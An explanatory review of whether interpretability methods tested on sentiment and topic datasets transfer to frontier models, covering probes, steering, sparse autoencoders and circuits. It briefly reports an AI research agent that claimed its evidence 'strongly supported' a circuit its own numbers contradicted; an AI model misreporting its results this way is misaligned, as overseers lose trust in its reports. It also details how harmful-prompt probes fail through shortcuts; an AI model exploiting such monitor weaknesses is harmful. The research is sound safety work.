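# Do interpretability methods proven on easy text classification transfer to frontier models?

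## What does it mean to test an interpretability method on text classification?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs, and sometimes to change those outputs by acting on the network's internals. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers for every token at each of its successive layers. Researchers call these lists activations. Activations don't come with labels such as "this passage is sarcastic" or "this statement is a lie", so researchers who propose a method for reading them need to test it on cases where they already know the right answer.

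In text classification, a model reads a text and must choose one label from a fixed list. People have already attached the correct label to thousands of texts, so a researcher who suspects that some pattern in the activations represents positive sentiment can check this against those labels in an afternoon. This kind of test is common, but it doesn't show whether a method that passes also works on the most capable models when they write freely and the property of interest is something like deception.

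### The datasets

Four English datasets recur in this work. SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, consists of phrases and sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) includes one item, "a casual intelligence", which a reader can guess is labelled positive. IMDB uses the same two labels for whole reviews by film-goers; *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) gives their typical length as about 230 words. An invented review in the same style might begin "I nearly switched it off after ten minutes, and I am so glad I didn't". Its label would be positive, although its opening words sound negative.

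The other two datasets are labeled by topic. AG News sorts news items of about 40 words into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. The invented item "Shares in the chipmaker fell 6 percent on Tuesday after it cut its sales forecast" belongs under Business, though someone could argue for Science/Technology. DBpedia sorts short Wikipedia summaries into 14 categories, including Company, Artist, Village and Album. An entry might read "Nether Combe is a village in the north of the county with 412 inhabitants", which contains the name of the correct category.

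Models do very well on all four. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared small BERT-family models, trained on each dataset, with the general chat models GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received only a prompt, sometimes with a few worked examples. The table shows macro-F1, an average over the classes that is close to accuracy when the classes are this balanced. The dataset sizes come from *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz, 2026), except for SST-2's, which comes from the PyTorch documentation.

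| Dataset | Labels | Items | Best small trained model | Best prompted chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 70,042 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| IMDB | 2 | 50,000 | 94.8 | 96.5 |
| AG News | 4 | 127,600 | 94.6 | 91.4 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 630,000 | 99.4 | 98.8 |

The SST-2 row may slightly overstate how well the trained models perform. Valdes Gonzalez's training, validation and test sets add up to exactly the 67,349 items in the official training portion, which suggests a new split of that portion alone. Many SST-2 items are fragments of the same sentence, so overlapping fragments could appear in both the training and test sets.

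The lower AG News score for chat models probably reflects the labels more than the models. De-Marcos and colleagues gave 1,000 AG News items to eleven chat models from late 2025. Each model agreed with the majority of the eleven on 90 to 97 percent of the items, but that majority matched the human labels on only 87 percent. The models mostly separate Business from Science/Technology in the same place, and the people who labelled the data drew the line elsewhere. Greater size also made little difference in *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026), where a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters scored 98.0 percent on Amazon product reviews, against 97.8 percent for one with 27 billion, and did worse than the smaller model on AG News. When scores are this close to the ceiling, it is hard to tell a good method from a mediocre one.

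### Four families of method

Feature attribution gives each word of the input a score for its contribution to the output. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, describe the usual presentation as a heatmap over the text or a ranked list of words. Techniques differ in how they arrive at the score, and the simplest deletes one word at a time:

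aᵢ = f(x) − f(x without word i)

where f(x) is the probability that the model gives to the label "positive". If "I enjoyed this film" gets 0.95 and the same sentence without "enjoyed" gets 0.55, the word scores 0.40. A close relative is the rationale, a short excerpt that leads the model to the same prediction as the full text. On a sentiment dataset an attribution method succeeds when the high-scoring words are the ones a person would underline. A stricter test removes those words together and looks for a change in the model's verdict that the removal of other words does not produce.

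A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input in place of the text. The usual version computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

h is the activation vector at some layer, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training changes w and b but not the language model. The probe succeeds if it is highly accurate on reviews it wasn't trained on. Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, probed LLaMA models layer by layer and found sentiment most concentrated in the middle layers, with accuracy up to 14 percent higher than prompting achieved. Activations can therefore contain more information about sentiment than a model's answers reveal. However, high probe accuracy shows only that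 the information is present, and the model may not use it.

Steering vectors go beyond reading. A researcher collects activations h⁺ from texts that have a property and h⁻ from texts that lack it, averages each group, and subtracts:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

While the model runs, the researcher replaces h with h + αv at a chosen layer. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α reverses the direction. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) use this method in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, with 100 contrasting pairs of texts per property, and note that earlier work had mostly tried it on multiple-choice questions and toy tasks. On those tasks, the method succeeds if adding the vector flips the model's answer, for example from "negative" to "positive" when it labels a review.

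Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start without any particular concept. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and each fᵢ measures how strongly the corresponding feature is present. Training penalises having many fᵢ active at once. People, or another language model, then read the texts on which a feature is strong and try to name it. On a sentiment dataset, an SAE does well if its dictionary contains a feature that is strong on praise and absent on complaints. It does better still if that feature predicts the labels about as well as a trained probe and turning it down makes the model's classification less positive.

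Researchers sometimes also require that the explanation not reduce accuracy. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers with an extra layer in which each neuron stands for a named concept, with 208 concepts for SST-2 and 476 for DBpedia. Their interpretable models reached 94.1 percent accuracy on SST-2, 94.5 on AG News and 99.3 on DBpedia, compared with 94.6, 95.1 and 99.2 for an ordinary trained RoBERTa model. They also asked people to rate whether the texts that most strongly activated a neuron fitted its concept. The accuracy comparison is a fair test of whether the extra layer does damage on these tasks, but it does not show whether the named concepts would still be sufficient on a task that was difficult for the model. Sun and colleagues also needed a different training procedure for models that generate text.

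### A worked example in two dimensions

Real activation vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show how a vector from a sentiment dataset can represent more than sentiment. Suppose the average activation is (2, 1.5) for positive reviews and (−1, 0.5) for negative reviews. The steering vector is the difference, v = (3, 1). Adding it with α = 1 to the average negative activation gives (−1, 0.5) + (3, 1) = (2, 1.5), the average positive activation. The model's answer flips, and the test counts as a success.

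Now suppose that the first coordinate tracks sentiment, the second tracks review length, and people in this dataset who liked a film happened to write more about it. The "sentiment" vector then also increases length, by one unit for every three units of sentiment. At α = 3, the same negative review moves to (8, 3.5), well beyond the average positive review in both coordinates. A classification test will not reveal the added length, since the only possible answers are positive and negative. The effect may appear as soon as the model writes its own review.

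A probe can have the same flaw. If its weights are v and its boundary is halfway between the two averages, at (0.5, 1), then b = −2.5. For an activation (x, y), the probe computes σ(3x + y − 2.5), which is 0.993 for the average positive review and 0.007 for the average negative one. A mildly negative but very long review at (−0.2, 5) gets σ(1.9), or about 0.87, so the probe classifies it as positive. If such reviews are rare in the dataset, accuracy barely drops. A researcher who knew about length could delete that part of the vector and keep (3, 0), and a good SAE might separate sentiment and length into different features in the first place. But nobody has a full list of the ways the two sets of reviews differ.

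Something similar happens in real models. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write matched positive and negative accounts of the same events, in four tones and for four kinds of reader, and kept 3,536 texts. They subtracted the activations of each negative text from those of the matching positive text in a Llama, a Mistral and a Gemma model. The average differences for new events were closely aligned with one shared direction, with cosines of 0.95 to 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. (In the toy example, the cosine between v and pure sentiment is also 0.95.) But for a single pair of texts, the shared direction typically accounted for only 17 to 30 percent of the squared length of the difference.

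Part of the remainder varied systematically with tone and audience. When Du and colleagues added tone components to Llama's activations, the tone of its sentences shifted, but the sentences kept the requested sentiment in 150 of 152 cases, so tone and sentiment are at least partly separable. Their design balanced every tone across positive and negative texts, so that tone cancels out of the average. Ordinary reviews aren't balanced this way, and a vector computed from them may well include tone. The exact shares should be treated with caution, because the texts were synthetic and the models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters. In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) used a different approach and reached the compatible conclusion that sentiment vectors are portable, but that sentiment follows a straight line only approximately.

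### The sentiment direction of Tigges and colleagues

In 2017, Radford and colleagues reported a single "sentiment neuron" in a language model with an older design than the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The best-known success in finding sentiment inside transformers is *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, by Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, which appeared as a preprint in October 2023 and at the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2024. They studied GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of openly available models, at sizes from 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

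They began with a template for a two-clause film review. It had one slot for an adjective and one for a verb, both positive or both negative, and the model had to complete it with a verdict on the film. They then computed a sentiment direction from the activations at the adjective using five methods, including the difference of means, the weights of a probe, and a clustering method that used no labels. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the five directions had cosines between 0.73 and 0.99 with one another, compared with 0.02 or less with a random direction. This agreement makes it unlikely that the result is an artifact of any one method, although all five used the same short list of adjectives.

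The direction also gave sensible results on text far from the template. Tigges and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the sentiment of tokens from ordinary web pages, choosing tokens with extreme scores along the direction. The sentiment indicated by the direction matched GPT-4's judgment for 78 to 89 percent of them, depending on the procedure. In 27 negated phrases, such as "don't doubt it", the score of the negated word usually changed sign between the first layer and the tenth, as expected if the later layers account for the negation.

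All of this evidence is correlational, and the work's reputation rests on its causal tests, mainly directional patching. The experimenter runs the model on a positive review and stores the activations, then runs it on a negative review of the same length. During the second run, the experimenter replaces the activation's component along the sentiment direction with the value from the first run and leaves everything else unchanged. If the model relies on that direction, its output should shift toward positive.

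In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the swap had less effect on real phrases than on template reviews, even though the concept and the model were the same. The most effective direction came from distributed alignment search, which trains the direction to maximize the effect of the swap. It flipped every verdict on the template reviews, but only 53.5 percent on 460 pairs of real phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, all of which the model had classified correctly beforehand. The plain difference of means fell much further, from 82 percent to 17 percent. Random directions flipped almost nothing in either case. Each figure is the best result across all layers from a change at a single layer, so a partial effect is not in itself a failure, but the drop from template to real text is still large.

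In a second test, Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction instead of swapping it. They took Treebank reviews that the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model classified correctly and deleted the direction at every token and every layer. Accuracy fell from 100 percent to 62 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the model lost 76 percent of its advantage over chance. Deleting random directions changed accuracy by less than one percent. Deleting the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points. Commas have no sentiment of their own, and Tigges and colleagues concluded that the model stores the preceding clause's sentiment at the punctuation mark and uses it later. In another task, with short stories about two people's likes and dislikes, swapping the activations at the commas had about as much effect as swapping those of the phrases before them.

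They also tried steering the model by subtracting larger and larger multiples of the direction as it continued a glowing review. The continuations became steadily more negative but stayed coherent. They showed this on one prompt, and they were wary of pushing activations outside their normal range.

Tigges and colleagues contrast their approach with the dictionary learning behind SAEs. An SAE produces many features that someone must then interpret. Tigges and colleagues instead chose a concept first and then looked for it, which takes fewer resources and works with toy data but leaves uncertainty about what they found. They suspected that their sentiment direction might split into several finer features, or might be only the main component that different sentiment tasks share. They said the long-term goal of such work was to detect deception, but granted that expecting a single "deception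 direction" seemed a bit naive.

### Four kinds of transfer

A text classification test differs from the practical use of a frontier model in the output format, the concept, the inputs and the model. These can change separately, and a method may still work after one of them changes but fail after another does.

In a classification test, the model picks from a few labels, and an intervention only has to change which one it picks. A deployed assistant writes paragraphs or code, so an intervention has to keep working over hundreds of tokens without making the rest of the text worse.

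The choice of concept matters because positive sentiment shows in individual words and people mostly agree about it, while deception depends on the situation and on what the model has represented as true. The same sentence can therefore be honest in one conversation and a lie in another.

A method fitted to one-sentence film reviews may later be used on different inputs, such as long conversations, other languages, or text written to defeat it. A property that merely correlated with the concept in the original data, as length did in the worked example, may correlate with something else in the new inputs.

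Finally, frontier models are far larger than GPT-2 or Pythia and have had long additional training as assistants and agents. Directions in one model's activations do not generally match those in another's, so researchers have to build a new probe, vector or autoencoder for each model. For a method to transfer, the procedure for building these tools has to work on the new model.

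## How common are sentiment and topic datasets in interpretability papers?

Nobody seems to have counted which datasets interpretability papers use across the whole field. Two surveys allow partial counts. The only other evidence is individual examples, which can show that papers still use sentiment and topic datasets but not how common this is.

### Two partial counts

The survey by Saha and colleagues has a 19-row table of the datasets used in the work it covers on models that read text in sequence and on attention, the mechanism that sets how much each word draws on the others. Six of the rows are sentiment or topic datasets. Three cover sentiment (SST, IMDB and Yelp business reviews), and three sort news by topic, though two of these are versions of AG News. A collection of tweets described only as "Classification" may be a seventh. The other rows include question answering, paraphrase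 detection and clinical records.

The papers use sentiment datasets more than the table suggests. Saha and colleagues give a paper-by-paper list of datasets for ten of them, published between 2017 and 2021. All ten used at least one sentiment dataset, nine used SST, and three used only sentiment datasets.

One of the field's best-known disputes relied largely on sentiment and topic datasets. In 2019 Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights don't explain a model's predictions, partly because shuffling the weights often produced similar outputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year with tests on SST, IMDB, two news-topic datasets and two clinical ones. On some of these datasets, a model with uniform attention did about as well as a normal one, which suggests that those tasks hardly needed attention.

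The ten papers were selected for discussion in the survey, so they are not a random sample, and all of them predate today's chat models. The same survey also covers probing studies of BERT, which mostly tested for grammar, such as parts of speech and sentence structure, rather than sentiment or topic.

The second count is about how suitable the available datasets are. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, went through 53 English text datasets that researchers had built or used for work on explanations. They wanted to know which ones could show whether an explanation helps a person make a real decision, and they set three basic criteria:

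- People must have a practical use for the model's output.
- The inputs must be ones that a deployed model could actually receive.
- The task must take a person notable effort, or be one that people do badly.

CommonsenseQA, a popular source of multiple-choice questions, fails the first criterion because people don't need a model to answer questions such as what a waiter does at the end of a meal. A set of laptop reviews fails the third criterion because the reviews average 15 words and a reader can judge them without help. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues set the threshold for effort at an average of 272 words, about a minute's reading, unless people were known to be bad at the task. A typical IMDB review, at about 230 words, would fall below that threshold.

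Thirty of the 53 datasets met the first two criteria, and 17 met all three. A fourth criterion asked for more than a low risk of harm if the decision goes wrong, and only six of the 17 had that. Two of the six turned out to contain damaged text, with truncated sentences and every form of "to be" replaced by "be". The remaining four are the ones that Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues recommend:

- Evidence Inference v2, with document retrieval added, asks whether a medical treatment changed an outcome.
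- SciFact-Open asks whether scientific papers support a claim.
- ContractNLI asks whether a statement follows from a non-disclosure agreement.
- The Indian Legal Documents Corpus asks whether a court will accept a petition.

A fifth criterion is that the model should be good enough to be worth consulting but not so good that it needs no oversight. Whether a dataset meets this criterion changes with the state of the art. A fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters raised the average score on ContractNLI's two main classes from 59.6 to 84.1, which made it sensible for the first time for people to work with a model on that dataset. The same model scored only 48.5 on Evidence Inference, too low to be useful. Models have become much better since that check, so some of the four datasets may now be too easy.

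A dataset that fails these criteria can still fairly test whether an explanation matches what the model computed. But the count shows how few of the available datasets resemble the high-stakes decisions people cite when they argue for interpretability.

### Attribution tests in 2025 and 2026

Newer tools and comparisons still use the older datasets. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package that compares eight feature attribution methods. It comes with three datasets: 2,000 film reviews labelled by sentiment, 20,000 social media posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal, and about 549,000 sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second. People have marked the words that justify each label, so the software can measure how well a method's highlights agree with theirs. Users can add their own data, but only for classification.

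The demonstration uses the film reviews. SHAP, which divides credit among words by a rule from game theory, agreed best with the human highlights, scoring 0.316 out of 1. The other seven methods scored between 0.293 and 0.297, so this measure barely distinguishes them on this dataset.

Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, compared Integrated Gradients, Attention Rollout and SHAP on one model, DistilBERT (a compact version of BERT), and one sentiment dataset, SST-2. Integrated Gradients measures how sensitive the output is to each word as the input changes gradually from a blank to the real sentence. Attention Rollout combines the attention weights of all the layers. Kancharla judged the methods by inspection and preferred Integrated Gradients because it highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". Kancharla faulted Attention Rollout for often highlighting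 punctuation and a marker token that has no meaning of its own.

That last judgment may be too harsh. Tigges and colleagues found that the Pythia model stores a clause's sentiment at the comma, so a highlighted comma isn't necessarily a mistake. DistilBERT may work differently, but a reader can't tell whether it does by looking for sentiment words among the highlights.

Other recent attribution papers use similar datasets. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) tests its text methods on SST-2, IMDB and AG News. *Learning to Explain* (2026) uses SST-2 and two other datasets, one on grammar and one on hate speech. On SST-2, human-marked explanations average three tokens.

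### Concept bottleneck language models

Concept bottleneck models go further than attribution by making the explanation part of the model. Sun and colleagues' classifiers scored slightly below an ordinary model on SST-2 and AG News, and slightly above it on DBpedia and Yelp reviews (98.1 percent against 97.8 on Yelp).

The neurons' meanings depend on the dataset's labels. Sun and colleagues asked ChatGPT to list concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. A second model scored each text's similarity to each concept. These scores were rough, so a correction step set a concept's score to zero whenever the text belonged to a different class. The correction raised accuracy on SST-2 from 90.1 to 94.1 percent, but it also gives a positive review that complains about the price a score of zero for "overpriced". The neurons therefore learn the named concept mixed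 with the class label, and on a two-class dataset that label is a large part of what there is to learn.

The neurons' names are still informative. When Sun and colleagues switched off the "overpriced" neuron, the predictions for 2,726 Yelp test reviews changed from negative to positive, and a separate model labeled 79 percent of those reviews as complaining about price. Human raters rated how well the names fit the neurons at 4.1 to 4.5 out of 5 on the three larger datasets. On SST-2 the rating was 3.5, the same as for a rival method.

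For text generation, Sun and colleagues added a bottleneck to Llama 3 8B and used the dataset labels as the concepts. The AG News model, for example, had one neuron each for world, sports, business and technology news. A few neurons can't hold everything a model needs to write, so a second, unnamed set ran alongside them. Adversarial training removed information about the concepts from this second set, because otherwise the model could have generated text without using the named neurons.

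To steer the model, they set one neuron to 100 and the others to 0, then had the model generate 100 tokens without a prompt. A RoBERTa classifier then classified the text. The table gives the share of texts classified as the intended class, and the last column gives the share expected from random guessing if all classes were equally common.

| Dataset | Concepts | Success rate | Without adversarial training | Guessing |
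|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| AG News | 4 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

These are good results on free text, but only the output format has changed. The concepts are still the dataset's labels, the model was fine-tuned on the dataset's texts, and the judge only has to choose among the same classes. The generated text was somewhat less fluent on three of the four datasets. On Yelp, its perplexity (how badly another language model predicts it) was 13.0, against 6.6 for an ordinary fine-tuned model. Sun and colleagues consider such gaps minor, since broken text can reach a perplexity of about 500.

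They also built one chatbot in which two neurons detect whether a request is benign or harmful and two others make the reply benign or toxic. It recognised toxic requests with 99.96 percent accuracy, and steering succeeded 91 percent of the time. Concepts don't have to come from dataset labels. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) examines Steerling-8B, a bottleneck model from Guide Labs with 33,732 medical concepts.

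Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, used the design of Sun and colleagues to steer several properties at once. Their main dataset again consists of reviews, now labelled for sentiment, gender, cuisine and tense. One steering method searches for bottleneck values that the model's built-in classifiers assign to the desired labels. The search found such values, but the resulting text matched the labels only 41 to 47 percent of the time, when chance was 42.5 percent. These values were three to seven times further from the training data than values that worked. A simpler method, which predicts the average bottleneck values for each combination of labels, reached 55 to 76 percent, even on a combination absent from training.

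Sun and colleagues set their neurons directly instead of using this search, so the failure doesn't invalidate their scores. But it shows that even on restaurant reviews, it is possible to satisfy a classifier inside the model without changing what the model writes.

### Early steering experiments

Steering research also began with sentiment and topic. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri et al., 2020) adjusted GPT-2's activations at every step of generation to raise the score from a small added model. That model was either a list of words on a topic, such as science or politics, or a sentiment classifier.

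In 2022, Subramani, Suresh and Peters searched for vectors that made GPT-2 reproduce a chosen sentence almost exactly. They also found that adding the difference between the average vectors for positive and negative Yelp sentences could reverse a sentence's sentiment. In 2023, Turner and colleagues introduced Activation Addition, which needs only a pair of contrasting prompts. Their examples included the pair "Love" and "Hate", and a vector that made GPT-2 XL talk about weddings. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) still cites both papers.

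These were sensible first experiments. Nobody knew whether adding a vector to a model's activations would produce coherent text, and a reader can easily tell when a text has become cheerful or started discussing weddings. By 2024, Rimsky and colleagues were steering Llama 2 on behaviours such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

### The small circuit tasks

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reconstruct the computation behind a behaviour, has largely avoided film reviews but has its own easy default tasks. The most familiar is indirect object identification. Given "Anna and Tom went to the station, and Tom gave a ticket to", the model should continue with "Anna". In 2022 Wang and colleagues studied this behaviour in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. They traced it to a circuit, meaning a small set of components and the connections between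 them.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) still relied on small models in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* They studied four tasks with published circuits. Three use GPT-2 small: predicting the indirect object of a sentence, completing a year so that it falls after one given earlier, and predicting the letters of an acronym. The fourth, completing the documentation of a Python function, uses a model with only four layers. They also studied ten small artificial models whose workings are known by construction.

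Published circuits are attractive because they serve as an answer key, but they vary in quality. Geng and colleagues measured how well each circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when activations from other prompts replace everything outside the circuit. The indirect object circuit gave the full model's answer 99 percent of the time, but the Python circuit did so only 34 percent of the time. Small, well-studied tasks are also enough to find a fault in a scoring method. In the same study, the usual score for comparing circuits gave a better rank to the circuit that behaved less like the model in 13 to 24 percent of the pairs that automatic search methods produced.

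Familiar tasks also cause a problem when AI agents do the research. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had AI agents replicate known results, including the circuits for indirect objects and acronyms. One agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the indirect object circuit, although its own circuit retained −4.2 percent of the model's performance. Bai and colleagues suspect that in such cases the agent recalled the published conclusion from its training data.

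### Why researchers keep using them

The most obvious reason to use these datasets is that the correct answers are known. Sun and colleagues say they used dataset labels as concepts so they could calculate how accurately the neurons detected each one. Human-marked explanations are rarer than labels, so a method that needs such explanations has few datasets to choose from. Kancharla says SST-2's short sentences make it easy to inspect every word.

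Labeling effort also matters. Asking a language model about each of 476 concepts for each of DBpedia's 560,000 training texts would take more than 266 million queries, so Sun and colleagues used similarity scores instead. For generation, they cut the three larger datasets to 100,000 texts each. Shortcuts like similarity scores can't supply labels for deception, because a text's wording alone doesn't reveal it.

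The third reason is comparability. Saha and colleagues say the field's most pressing need is arguably a widely accepted way to evaluate explanations. Until one exists, a new result is easiest to compare with earlier results on the same data, and often on the same model. Bing and Shao (2026) included a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 model because every method they wanted to compare against had used it.

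## Why can a high score on an easy dataset mislead?

Researchers keep using SST-2 partly to compare new results with old ones, but comparisons between high-scoring methods depend on few items. The validation set has 872 items, so a method that scores 95 percent makes only about 44 mistakes. A high score can also come from a pattern that happens to accompany the label in one dataset. Finally, a detector tested on equal numbers of positive and negative items can look far more useful than it would be if the thing it detects were rare.

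### Too few errors to compare

The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if the researcher drew another set of items of the same size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for items that are either right or wrong:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For an accuracy of p = 0.95 on n = 872 items, the standard error is 0.74 percentage points. If a researcher tests two methods on separate samples of this size, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 1.04 points. The difference then has to reach 1.96 × 1.04, or about 2 points, to be significant at the usual 95 percent level. Scores of 94.5 and 95.9 would therefore be compatible with two equally good methods.

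Testing both methods on the same items helps because items that are hard for one are usually hard for the other. An unlucky draw of hard items then lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes McNemar's test, the standard paired test for classifiers, which uses only the items that exactly one method gets right.

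Suppose method A gets 833 of the 872 items right and method B gets 823, a lead of 1.15 points. That lead is only 1.1 standard errors by the unpaired formula. But if A alone is right on 15 items and B alone on 5, the lead is harder to dismiss as chance. If the methods were equally good, each of those 20 disagreements would be equally likely to favor A or B, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur about 4 percent of the time. The same ten-item lead would be unremarkable if it came from 60 disagreements split 35 to 25.

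Pairing doesn't entirely solve the problem. SST-2's official test set has 1,821 items, and the best model in May 2020 scored 97.2 percent. Card and colleagues estimated that a new model would have to beat it by 1.02 points for a paired test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. Among the papers they surveyed, those claiming a new best result on SST-2 reported an average gain of 0.57 points.

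*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that, for models that generate their answers, averaging over repeated attempts makes it possible to detect smaller differences than pairing alone. On a set of 164 programming problems, pairing reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to 8, and adding averaging reduced it to between 2 and 4. Averaging doesn't help with an ordinary probe, which always gives the same output for the same activations.

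A larger test set makes small differences between methods easier to detect. DBpedia has 70,000 test items, so at 99 percent accuracy a difference of 0.1 percentage points could be detected even if each method were tested on a separate sample of that size. But when so few errors remain, many of them may come from disputable labels, like those on the border between Business and Science/Technology in AG News. A method can raise its score on such a dataset by learning how the labellers happened to decide those cases.

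Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest observed score. By their index, 29 of 60 language model benchmarks had high or very high saturation. They add that saturation isn't a fault in itself, since on a valid benchmark it can mean that models have mastered the task. Models have probably mastered film-review sentiment, but that still leaves little room to rank methods by accuracy.

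### Shortcuts in detectors of harmful prompts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in one dataset but isn't the property of interest, such as review length in the worked example. Better statistics can't reveal a shortcut, because a probe that relies on one really does score well on data from the same source.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether probes that detect harmful prompts rely on shortcuts. They took at most 500 prompts from each of seven datasets of harmful prompts and four of ordinary ones, and used seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained the probes on the last layer's activations at the final token. When the test prompts came from the same two datasets as the training prompts, accuracy was above 98 percent in every combination.

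They then trained probes on one harmful dataset plus Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and tested them on three unseen datasets. Dolly contains only harmless prompts, so accuracy there is the share the probe labels harmless. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy is the share it labels harmful. The table gives the results in percent for the largest model in each family.

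| Model | Harmful training data | Same sources | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 87.6 | 21.0 | 36.2 |
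| Qwen2.5 72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.8 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

A probe that detects none of the harmful prompts in HarmBench has learned something other than harmfulness, plausibly the form of the prompt. Alpaca and AdvBench both consist largely of instructions, while ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions. A probe that treated questions as harmful and instructions as harmless would do well in training and then classify AdvBench's prompts as harmless.

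Three further experiments support the idea that surface patterns are to blame. In the first, Wang and colleagues trained Naive Bayes classifiers, which see only counts of words and short phrases, on the same pairs of datasets, and these scored between 0.84 and 1.00, mostly above 0.95. The original test therefore could not distinguish a probe that detects harmful meaning from a classifier that only counts words, though this doesn't prove that the probes rely on the same words.

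In the next experiment, GPT-4o made harmful prompts harmless but kept their sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts classified only 8 to 37 percent of these rewrites as harmless. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites to change their form as well, the share rose to between 83 and 100 percent. Some of the rewrites are in odd English, which may have made the probes slightly less accurate. Testing the probes on paraphrases that stay harmful would also help, since a probe that labels everything in an unfamiliar style as harmless would do well on this last test.

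Finally, the probes flagged 40 to 80 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest. These prompts contain alarming words, as in "How to kill a Python process".

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5 percent of the prompts in each of four datasets, including HarmBench and AdvBench. The probes did not need this knowledge to score well on their training data, because every prompt there that had the form of a harmful one was harmful.

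More varied training data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, pooled 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts, totalling 105,000 items, and repeatedly trained a probe on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC fell to 0.912, from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset appears in both the training and test data. On three other models it fell by 0.08 to 0.165. A classifier using the SAE features identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6 percent of the time. Eleven of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognising the dataset was often enough to tell whether a prompt was harmful. Fomin doesn't claim to have proved that this caused the drop, and removing the 14 features that looked most like shortcuts changed the AUROC by only 0.001.

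### Asking the model to classify the prompt first

A follow-up paper, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, October 2026), recovers part of the loss by changing what the model is doing when the probe reads its activations. After the user's message, the system gives the model a short instruction to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of this instruction, which the system then discards so that it doesn't affect the answer to the user.

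Tillman and Mossing (2025) introduced the idea in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They tested it at OpenAI on GPT-4o, using data on content moderation and factual errors, and about 10,000 film reviews labelled by sentiment. They found it most useful when training data was scarce or came from a different source than the test data.

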